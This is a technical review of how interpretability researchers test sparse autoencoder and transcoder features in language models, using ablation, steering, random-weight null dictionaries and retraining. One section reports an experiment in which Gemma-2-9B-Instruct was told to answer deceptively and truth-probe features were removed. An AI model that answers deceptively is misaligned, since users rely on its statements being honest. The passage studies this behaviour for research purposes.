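Bricken and colleagues (2023) first estimated the Arabic feature's effect without intervening. They multiplied its decoder direction by the model's output weights, approximating the normalisation step in between, to see which tokens the feature makes more likely. Most tokens had values near zero, but a small, separate group of Arabic characters and the token fragments that make them up had high values. For the neuron whose activation correlated best with the feature's, Russian and Korean tokens had some of the highest values, while the values for Arabic tokens were only slightly positive on the whole.

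Such an estimate can exaggerate a feature's importance if, for example, the feature fires only where other features have already made Arabic tokens very unlikely. The researchers therefore ran the model on real text, set the feature to zero on every token and let the model continue. Its predictions of Arabic script became worse, especially where the feature had been more active. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

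They also gave the model the numbers from one to ten, pinned the feature at its highest observed value and sampled a continuation. They report that the continuation agreed with the Arabic label.

These tests show that the feature affects the output, but they were unusually easy because the model has only one layer. A feature's effect on the token scores is therefore almost proportional to its activation, and no later layers can transform the effect or compensate for it. The researchers also removed the feature as a whole, so the tests don't show whether the 27 neurons with large decoder weights account for the effect.

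### Addition in Llama

Research on addition connects features more directly to neurons. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer, whose activations rise and fall periodically as the two numbers change. Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for these neurons in three public transcoders and found matching neuron features. When they removed these features' contributions, the model's accuracy at addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

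The match is good evidence because Feucht and colleagues found the addition neurons without using a transcoder, which also shows that a transcoder isn't needed to find them. Other features wrote to the part of the residual stream that the addition neurons use, but they were less similar to the neurons and had no strong effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider these other features an artefact of transcoder training.

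### Comparing small changes

An ablation usually makes a large change to the activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the MLP block and a transcoder respond to very small changes in their input. They used the Jacobian, a table with one entry for each pair of input and output coordinates. Each entry is the rate at which the output coordinate changes with the input coordinate at one particular token.

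The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of terms, one for each active feature. Each term converts a small input change along the feature's encoder weights into an output change along its decoder direction. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features together.

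They conclude that the other features contribute little to explaining the layer's local behaviour. But the measure favours features that copy single neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum with one term per neuron. Suppose a feature combines $k$ equally important neurons, whose input directions are all perpendicular to one another, as are their output directions. Its term then connects every neuron's input to every neuron's output, while the MLP connects each neuron's input only to its own output. Even if these are the only active neurons, the cosine similarity is

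$$\frac{k}{k\sqrt{k}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}},$$

which is 1 for a single neuron and about 0.33 for nine. Several such features could in principle cancel one another's extra connections, and the score of 0.05 suggests that in this transcoder they don't. It is still weaker evidence against any single feature than it first appears, and it says nothing about large changes such as ablations.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the whole layer with its most active neurons and a linear map trained to correct their output. This changed the model's predictions less than replacing the layer with a transcoder did, although the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output better. They think this suggests that some of what transcoders learn helps reconstruction but has little effect on behaviour. The linear map had an advantage, however, because it was trained partly on the model's predictions.

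### Steering with neuron groups

Shafran and colleagues steered models with their factorised features. Each feature is already a short list of neurons, so steering with it directly tests its neuron set.

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B the prompt "I think that" and amplified one feature while the model wrote a continuation. Features differ in how strongly they affect a model, so they adjusted the amplification of each one until the output probabilities shifted by one of seven preset amounts. They also tried the reverse of each feature, in case the feature suppressed its concept. A language model scored the resulting 112 continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept, and the researchers kept each feature's best result.

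The neuron groups steered better than public autoencoder features in every layer tested. They often matched or outperformed difference-in-means, a method that needs labelled examples. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on neutral text from the average activation on text about a concept.

The comparison between methods is reasonably fair, since the steering strength for each was chosen from the same set. But the test is weaker evidence for the concept labels, because for features in later layers, a language model wrote the label from the tokens that the feature makes most and least likely. If a feature favours the tokens "Python" and "JavaScript", it will get a label about programming, and we would already expect steering with it to produce text about programming.

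The researchers ran a more specific test on the days of the week in GPT-2 Large. They amplified the neurons that all seven features share and, separately, the neurons that belong to only one day's feature. The table shows the change in the model's scores for the names of the days.

| Amplified neurons | Change for that day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
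| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all days | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |

Amplifying the shared neurons favours all the days about equally, which supports the label "days of the week" for them. Amplifying a day's own neurons favours that day over the others, although Tuesday's do this mainly by lowering the other days. The days serve as controls for one another, because all the rows would look alike if amplifying any group of neurons simply favoured common words.

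### Information that the model does not use

Tiwari and colleagues examined the difference between information that a classifier can read from a model and information that affects the model's behaviour. They started with a probe, a simple classifier that distinguished true statements from false ones using a weighted sum of the model's activations. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and asked it whether various factual statements were true or false.

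They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features once by the similarity between each feature's decoder direction and the probe's weights, and once by the slope of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the feature's activation. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

The researchers then removed features that ranked highly in both lists, an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe, and an equal number chosen at random. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing probe-only features changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes were not a sign of general breakdown.

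The gap was smaller in a stricter test, when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%, and removing random features again changed 1%. Both groups clearly still matter, but the difference between them is modest.

The size of the change to the activations doesn't explain the results. The 16 features most similar to the probe accounted for 13.9% of the activation vector's length, more than twice as much as 16 shared features, yet removing them changed about half as many answers. Neither ranking by itself was good at identifying the features that affect answers. Removing the 16 features with the steepest slopes changed only 5.4% of answers, perhaps because some of them were rarely active.

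In a test with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". We would expect this if the features provide evidence for the answer "True". Removing the features did not make the model more honest, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

### Effects through an unusual pathway

An intervention can change the output in the expected way without using the model's normal pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They studied subspace patching, which involves running a model on two inputs and copying from one run to the other only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction.

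For example, a network might turn a number $x$ into three neuron activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and output the third plus twice the second. The output is always $x$, and only the third neuron contributes to it. The first neuron follows the input, but its output weight is zero, and the second is never active even though it has the largest output weight.

Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from an input of 3 into an input of 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1) and the output from 1 to 3. The patch uses information from the first neuron, which the network ignores, to activate the second, which is normally silent. The third neuron, which normally determines the output, doesn't change, so the patch only appears to have found where the network stores its input.

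Makelov, Lange and Nanda found similar directions in GPT-2 Small when they searched for a direction that controlled which of two names the model predicted. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the criterion for an illusion was too broad because it also rejects intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their directions. They disputed that the examples were illusions, but agreed that they had been useful to the field.

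Autoencoder features are less prone to this problem than directions found by searching for an effect on the output. An autoencoder trained on the three-neuron network would learn the direction $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, because the second neuron never varies. Removing that feature would correctly reduce the output to zero, but its neuron set would still wrongly include the first neuron, which has no effect on the output. Switching off the first and third neurons separately would reveal this.

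Interventions on a learned feature can also produce activations that never occur naturally. Suppose a Korean text gives neuron activations of (1.4, 1.2, 0) instead of the ideal (1.6, 1.2, 0). With the encoder weights from the earlier example, the Korean feature has an activation of about 1.82, and subtracting its contribution leaves about (−0.05, 0.11, 0). The first value is negative, which a ReLU neuron can never output. A value of −0.05 may do little harm, but pinning a feature at its maximum on every token takes the model much further from its usual state.

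One safeguard is to vary the feature's activation gradually and see whether the output changes with it. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did this with a feature that tends to be more active on brighter neutrino events. Setting it to zero increased the error in the model's predicted direction by 15 degrees on bright events with little noise, a very large effect. But raising it above its natural value also increased the error. If the model had used the feature as a measure of brightness, one might expect lowering and raising it to change the output differently. They concluded that the feature has to stay near its usual value for the model's activations to make sense. They did not accept the label "brightness", which had already failed their tests on matched events.

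### When removal changes nothing

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested eight features of an image classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft. He chose features that seemed to represent recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, he used the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly. Removing the feature everywhere in an image changed no predictions.

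When Sharma blurred the patch that activated the feature, along with its immediate surroundings, 22% of predictions changed, compared with 4.5% when he blurred a random region of the same size. The classifier therefore depends on these parts of the image, but not on any one of the eight features alone. He suggests that the evidence for an aircraft type is spread over several features and places. Blurring the landing gear affects all the features that respond to that region, while an ablation removes only one.

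Counting changed predictions also misses small effects. Removing a feature lowered the score of the correct aircraft by 0.098 on average, while removing a random feature had almost no effect, which suggests that the features contribute something. The wider blur lowered the score by 4.5 and still left 78% of predictions unchanged, so a drop of 0.098 was unlikely to change any.

With complete redundancy, even the scores may stay the same. Suppose two learned features have activations $a$ and $b$, and a later layer computes

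$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

If both features are 1, the result is 1. Removing either one leaves the result at 1, and only removing both lowers it to 0. Testing one feature at a time would therefore suggest that the model uses neither. In a deep model, later layers can also partly make up for a missing contribution, which researchers call self-repair.

Redundancy is especially likely when an autoencoder has split an underlying feature into several learned ones. For example, the Arabic script feature is one of several that respond to Arabic. Researchers can account for this by removing related features together and comparing the result with removing a control group of the same size. Sets of neurons need the same test, because other neurons may compensate for the removed ones.

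Removing larger groups of features creates other problems. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of their shared features, the proportion of answers that changed rose to 31% with 96 features, then fell to 10% with all 126. The last 30 features pushed the model's preference in the opposite direction, so removing them cancelled much of the effect. A group may also include a feature that the model needs for unrelated reasons. In one of the dictionaries that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained, such a feature made a whole family seem important.

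If changing a whole group of features has no effect on one output, the model may still use them for another. Removing feature 640, the "bright and clean" one, had hardly changed the neutrino model's predicted direction. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found that removing 194 features that respond more to cleaner events and giving noisy events the activations of clean ones also made no difference. In case the original dictionary was unsuitable, they trained others to preserve the direction prediction. Some of these contained features similar to 640, but the prediction did not depend on them.

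They then trained a small network to estimate the error of the direction prediction from the same 256 numbers, without changing the model that produced them. Removing feature 640 raised the estimated error by about a third, far more than removing the matched controls. Removing the 194 features roughly doubled it. Both tests used the same feature and representation, but how noisy an event is matters much more for estimating the error than for predicting the direction.

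## Comparing with dictionaries that have random parts

A high label score, such as 0.88 out of 1, is evidence that a dictionary learned a feature only if a dictionary that could not have learned it scores clearly lower on the same test. Researchers check this with a null dictionary, in which some part is random. If the null dictionary does about as well, the score may be high because the test is easy or because there are thousands of features to choose from.

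To build a null dictionary, one can give the language model random weights and train an ordinary autoencoder on its activations. This shows whether a score depends on what the model has learned. Alternatively, one can keep the trained model and fix part of the autoencoder at random values, which shows whether the score depends on what the autoencoder has learned.

### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Alongside each ordinary model, they used four altered versions:

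- All weights are random, with the same mean and variance as in each of the trained weight matrices.
- The weights are random in the same way, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings (the vectors through which tokens enter the model) and its output weights.
- The weights are the ones the model had before training began.
- The weights are the trained ones, but each token enters as a fresh random vector every time it occurs, so no word has a consistent representation. This version is a control on which labels should fail.

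A language model labeled 100 features per dictionary, writing each label from examples that activate the feature. It was then given text with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and for the three versions with random weights overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random weights.

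The label scores also changed little with the quality of the autoencoder. In Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained a very small dictionary with only four active features per token. It reconstructed the activations much worse than their usual dictionaries did, but its label scores were similar.

The control suggests an explanation. In a random model, the word "papers" still enters as the same vector each time, and random layers preserve much of this regularity. If an activation vector is a sparse sum of directions, $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

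$$Wx = \sum_i z_i\,(W d_i),$$

which is a sum of new directions with the same sparse coefficients. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "papers" even though the model has learned nothing about papers. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

Trained and random models did differ in some respects. Random versions of the smallest models had relatively low label scores, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. A clearer difference appeared when the researchers measured how many different tokens a feature responds to. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

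$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t.$$

Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and about 2.08 for one that responds equally to eight. It rose in later layers of trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not show this rise. High-entropy features in random models also tended to have poor label scores, whereas some features in trained models responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels. Those trained-model features are the best candidates for something the model has learned, and an average over the dictionary hides them.

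Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the results, also attributed the similar scores to single-token features, because "activates on this word" is the easiest kind of label to write and check. One predicted that features from random models would prove much worse on closer inspection. Another was not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model. The discussion quotes Bricken and colleagues, who in 2023 trained an autoencoder on a random version of their one-layer transformer as a control. They found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others.

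*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions, without an autoencoder, and separates trained from random models more clearly. In three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, detection scores were 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights and 0.60 to 0.68 with random ones. An unsupervised search of the random models found one feature among 600 candidates, and that feature responded to unrelated words.

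For a concept such as Arabic script, the version that keeps the trained embeddings is the harder comparison. If the embeddings are random too, different Arabic characters have unrelated vectors, and a single feature for all of them is unlikely. Trained embeddings may already be similar for Arabic characters, so an autoencoder could find an Arabic feature even if the layers in between contribute nothing to it.

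### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Besides their test on artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones on real activations. They used the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 learned features for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, and each autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. They built three kinds of null dictionary:

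- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder trains as usual.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights keep their random starting values. Training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- With a loosely held decoder, which the researchers call "soft-frozen", each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start.

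They compared explained variance, label scores and two tests from *SAEBench*, a standard suite by Karvonen and colleagues (2025). The first test, sparse probing, measures whether a few features are enough to recognise a known concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. For each concept, it selects the features whose average activations differ most between texts with and without the concept. It then trains a simple classifier on those features and reports its accuracy, which would be 0.50 for guessing.

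RAVEL, the causal editing test, measures whether an edit can change a single fact without changing related ones. For example, it encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the autoencoder and learns which feature activations to copy from Tokyo to Paris. After a successful edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others. Because the choice of features to copy is trained, a good score is evidence about a group of features rather than any one of them.

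The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Loosely held decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

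For JumpReLU autoencoders, explained variance was 0.85 after full training, 0.79 with a loosely held decoder, 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder.

To measure label quality, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model label 200 features per dictionary, then use each label to predict which of 100 text sequences activate the feature. Half of the sequences activated the feature and the others were random text, so a fairly vague label could score well. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK dictionary and 0.88 for the loosely held one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Some features in the partly random dictionaries had abstract labels, such as expressions of future events and deadlines.

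Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but no single baseline did so on every test. The figures in their abstract come from different baselines. The probing result (0.69 against 0.72) comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing result (0.73 against 0.72) comes from the loosely held one.

Some of the gaps are also larger than they look. In single-feature probing, the trained dictionary's accuracy is 0.22 above guessing and the loosely held one's is 0.16, which is more than a quarter lower. At the other two layers, some frozen dictionaries scored more than 0.11 below the trained ones.

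Causal editing has no such obvious baseline, but an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it fails to change the intended fact and leaves all the others alone. The frozen decoder's score of 0.55 therefore reflects almost no useful editing. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, even the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One null dictionary for Llama had collapsed, with an explained variance of zero, and still scored 0.485. Similar editing scores at those layers are therefore weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good.

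The dictionary with a frozen decoder did well on probing even though its decoder directions were random. This can happen because probing uses only feature activations, which come from the encoder. If someone trained such a dictionary on neuron activations and picked the neurons with the largest decoder weights for each feature, these sets would be random too. A good probing score is therefore no evidence for a neuron set based on decoder weights. Korznikov and colleagues worked on the residual stream and did not test neuron sets.

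### How much a loosely held decoder can learn

The loosely held decoder produced the closest matches in reconstruction, labelling and editing, but it is a poor example of a dictionary that cannot learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $v$ is any perpendicular direction of length one. Training can choose $v$ freely. If it chooses the direction of an underlying feature, the learned feature will have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to it. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries, so a purely random direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

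Korznikov and colleagues describe the permitted changes as vanishingly small. They calculate that the chance of any random start being within 0.8 of a given underlying feature is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation correctly rules out close alignment, but it easily allows the partial alignment in the formula.

Partial alignment could be enough to identify the correct neurons. Suppose an autoencoder works on 10,240 neurons and the learned part $v$ is spread equally over nine of them. Each of the nine gets a decoder weight of about 0.2 from $v$, while the random part typically contributes about 0.008 per neuron. Sorting by decoder weight would put the right nine neurons at the top, although most of the direction's squared length comes from the random part.

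The researchers also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, the single-feature probing score to 0.64 and the causal editing score to 0.68. The small effect on probing and editing supports their view that these scores are insensitive to the decoder's exact directions. But even at 0.95, the learned part of a direction can be 0.31 of its length, about 15 times the typical similarity between random directions.

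They chose this baseline after noticing that most decoder directions in an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder were still near their random start after 5% of training. Explained variance had already reached 0.80 by then, compared with 0.86 at the end. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu reports a similar delay in a small transformer, where reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20 but decoder directions from separate runs kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction stops improving may therefore be interpreting directions that are still partly random.

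### When a gap is large enough to count

Small differences can also be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same public autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed of the test. From the variation, he calculated how far apart two single runs must be for the difference to be reliable:

| Test | Smallest reliable difference |
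|---|---|
| Probing, one feature | 0.035 |
| Probing, five features | 0.012 |
| Label score | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 |

By this standard, a single-run probing gap of 0.03 between a trained dictionary and one with a frozen decoder could be noise. The margins don't account for differences between training runs, which can be much larger. The editing scores of the fully trained dictionaries at this layer had a standard deviation of almost 0.05 across three runs, so the loosely held decoder's lead of 0.01 isn't significant. A newer version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of five, and a difference of only 0.004 is enough to meet the standard for one feature. Chanin also found that some scores on two other tests in the suite fell as the autoencoder trained, so an untrained dictionary could beat a trained one on those tests.

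Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with every null version at all three layers. The trained dictionaries did significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-feature probing in 21, and on causal editing in 20. With three runs per dictionary, the comparisons that showed no significant advantage are weak evidence that the dictionaries are equal. The researchers present the results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

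### A null test for one feature

To test a single feature, one should randomise the part that the claim depends on and choose a score that uses that part. For the Arabic feature, this could mean:

| Claim | What to randomise | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The feature detects Arabic script | Encoder weights | Specificity and sensitivity on new text, including near misses |
| Its decoder weights identify the right neurons | Decoder directions | Loss of Arabic predictions after subtracting the feature from those neurons only |
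| The model's layers learned to represent Arabic script | The model's weights, except embeddings and output weights | Specificity and sensitivity on new text |

The last comparison can't use the effect on predictions, because a model with random weights predicts badly whatever one removes. A loosely held decoder is a useful addition to the second comparison if one treats it as a weaker learner rather than a random dictionary.

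The null dictionary should have the same size, L0 and training data as the original, and its best match should be selected in the same way. If the Arabic feature was the best of 4,096 candidates, it should be compared with the best of 4,096 null features, again with separate texts for choosing and scoring.

*SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, shows why random directions should be matched to trained features before the two are compared. About half of all random directions respond positively to any given token, so the study kept only the 24 strongest on each token, as it did for the trained features. A classifier then selected 107 trained features and 408 random directions. To equalize the numbers, the main comparison used only the 107 random directions with the largest weights, and the trained features scored higher.

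Training a null dictionary takes time. Each autoencoder in the study by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor. A faster first step is to use random encoder directions with no training. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used this check on its claim that fine-tuning changes a model's activations in a recognisable way. A single random dictionary detected the change about as well as the trained one, so the researchers concluded that the detection was not evidence about trained autoencoder features. The change was still real, and they could detect it without training an autoencoder.

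Several null dictionaries with different seeds are better than one. If a trained dictionary were no better than 19 null ones, its best Arabic feature would rank first among the 20 only 5% of the time. Korznikov and colleagues recommend using several seeds where possible and judging the gap on each test separately, instead of combining the results into a single pass or fail.

Suppose the Arabic feature gets an F1 score of 0.85 on new text and the best null feature gets 0.83. This test then does not show that training the randomised part was necessary to detect Arabic script. But the feature isn't necessarily spurious. The test may be too easy, in which case adding near misses such as Persian and Hebrew could widen the gap, or the null dictionary may have learned the same feature with its trained parts.

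If the null feature gets only 0.40, chance and searching are poor explanations for the learned feature's score. The learned feature could still be mixed, because a unit that responds to both Arabic script and HTTP requests may detect Arabic much better than any random unit.

Comparing whole dictionaries can't replace this test. If half the features in a trained dictionary have a label score of 1.0 and half have 0.76, the average is 0.88, the same as in a null dictionary where every feature scores 0.88. How the averages compare is therefore no reason to reject a feature from the better half or to trust one from the worse half.

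## Retraining to see whether the same feature returns

A feature that clearly beats its null counterparts could still be an accident of one training run. To check, one can train a second autoencoder on the same activations with the same settings but a different seed, and look for the feature in the new dictionary. If the autoencoders work on neuron activations, entry 17 of a decoder direction refers to neuron 17 in both runs, so one can also see whether the feature has the same neuron set in each.

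In 2023, Bricken and colleagues made an early comparison of a different kind, matching learned features between two separately trained language models. They found a pair whose activations had a correlation of 0.91, and took such matches as a sign that features exist beyond individual models. But neuron 17 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 17 in another, so a match between models is better evidence for a feature's concept label than for the set of neurons assigned to it.

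### Pairing the features

The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so a feature that returns after retraining can appear at any position. Researchers usually look for it using the cosine similarity between decoder directions. They can match each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, though several features may then share a match, or they can use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

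For example, suppose the first run has decoder directions at 0° and 60° in a plane, and the second has directions at 35° and 100°. Both first-run features have the one at 35° as their nearest neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm pairs 0° with 35° and 60° with 100°, because the total similarity is 1.59, compared with 0.73 for the alternative pairing. The feature at 60° is therefore matched to one with a similarity of 0.77, although its similarity to the one at 35° is 0.91. In practice, nearest-neighbour matching and the Hungarian algorithm seldom disagree about which features have a good match.

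Most studies count a similarity of 0.7 or more as a match. That is far above chance, since the best of 4,096 random directions over 512 neurons would typically reach only about 0.16. But two features can reach 0.7 with different sets of neurons. If each spreads its weight equally over ten neurons and they share seven, their similarity is exactly 0.7. It therefore helps to count the shared neurons as well. The Arabic feature's set has 27 of the 512 neurons, and two random sets of that size would share one or two.

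The signs of the weights matter too. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value of the cosine similarity, so two opposite directions can count as a match. Matching them would be a mistake for a neuron set, because one feature lowers every neuron that the other raises.

### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 learned features on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard, and 30% did for autoencoders with 131,072 features on an MLP block of Llama 3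 8B.

Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. The overlap between runs fell when dictionaries were larger or more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders with the usual sparsity penalty overlapped more between runs than TopK ones, even at equal sparsity. Earlier studies of ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features returned, though with smaller dictionaries.

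Some of the features missing from the other run were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations with a score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

Retraining once shows only whether each feature returns in that run. To estimate how often each feature returns, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2. Most features came back either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues required only a decoder match, and their dictionaries were smaller.

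Few researchers can afford 96 runs, and a handful of runs leaves considerable uncertainty about how often a feature returns. For example, a feature that returns in 55% of retrainings on average has about a 5% chance of returning in all five of five retrainings.

The runs also need different starting weights. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same random seed. Similar features in two of those autoencoders are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

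Shared starting weights may also affect the results of Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met the standard of Paulo and Belrose rose from 2% with 5 million vectors to 29% with 50 million. For a ReLU autoencoder, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference's at 25 million vectors, so it is a poor guide to when the features have stopped changing. In two of the three example pairs in the paper, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had the same random start. Runs with different seeds might therefore agree less.

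### Features that match one neuron

Features that return often resemble single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as returning if the other run had a feature whose encoder and decoder similarities to it were both above 0.7.

| Features in the dictionary | Features that return | Returning features that match one neuron |
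|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

The largest dictionary is about 30 times the size of the smallest but has just over twice as many returning features. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if you count positive and negative activations separately. A million-feature transcoder therefore had about as many returning features as the layer has units.

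In Shabalin and Piotrowski's JumpReLU transcoder with 262,144 features, about 67,000 features returned, but only 13,000 matched a neuron. So at least four-fifths of the returning features had no single-neuron counterpart, and the researchers leave open what these features are. These results don't support, as a general rule, their conclusion that most of the features transcoders learn reliably are neuron features.

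When the test was repeated with two TopK autoencoders on the same layer's MLP output, 83.4% of the features that matched a neuron returned, compared with 1.2% of the others. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use such an autoencoder to find groups of neurons, because an autoencoder is least needed for features that copy a single neuron. Autoencoders trained directly on neuron activations may behave differently.

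### Dependence on the starting weights

Leftover randomness explains some of the failures, because features without a matching neuron in the TopK transcoders keep much of their random starting encoder weights. One can write such weights, scaled to length one, as

$$e = c\,r + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,v,$$

where $r$ is the random start, $v$ is the learned part and $c$ is the similarity to the start. A second run has a different random start, which in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to both $r$ and $v$. Even if it learns exactly the same $v$ and has the same $c$, the similarity between the two sets of encoder weights is only about $1-c^2$.

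For the median of $c = 0.48$ this is 0.77, just enough to count as a match. Once $c$ exceeds about 0.55, the feature counts as missing even though both runs learned the same thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski found values of $c$ spread almost evenly over the whole range, so many of their features were unlikely to count as matches. Neuron features, by contrast, ended up nearly perpendicular to their random starting directions.

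Most active JumpReLU features move far from their starting points during training. This is consistent with more features returning on retraining with JumpReLU, but the two training procedures also differed in other ways.

The starting weights can also determine which neurons a feature gets. In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized each feature's encoder weights to the input direction of a randomly chosen neuron plus a little noise, and set the decoder to zero. After training, 92% of features had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after ordinary random initialization. Training reached the same loss faster.

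Two dictionaries can therefore fit a layer equally well even if one assigns nearly all its features to single neurons and the other assigns only about a ninth of its features that way. This means we can't use the loss to tell which assignment is right. Agreement between two runs that are both initialized from neuron directions wouldn't be enough either, because some of the agreement would come from the shared initialization.

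### Similar directions, different effects

High decoder similarity shows that two features add the same pattern to the activations, but not that they do so on the same inputs. For instance, one might add an Arabic pattern in news articles and the other in poetry. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that, even if both autoencoders reconstruct perfectly, two features can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together.

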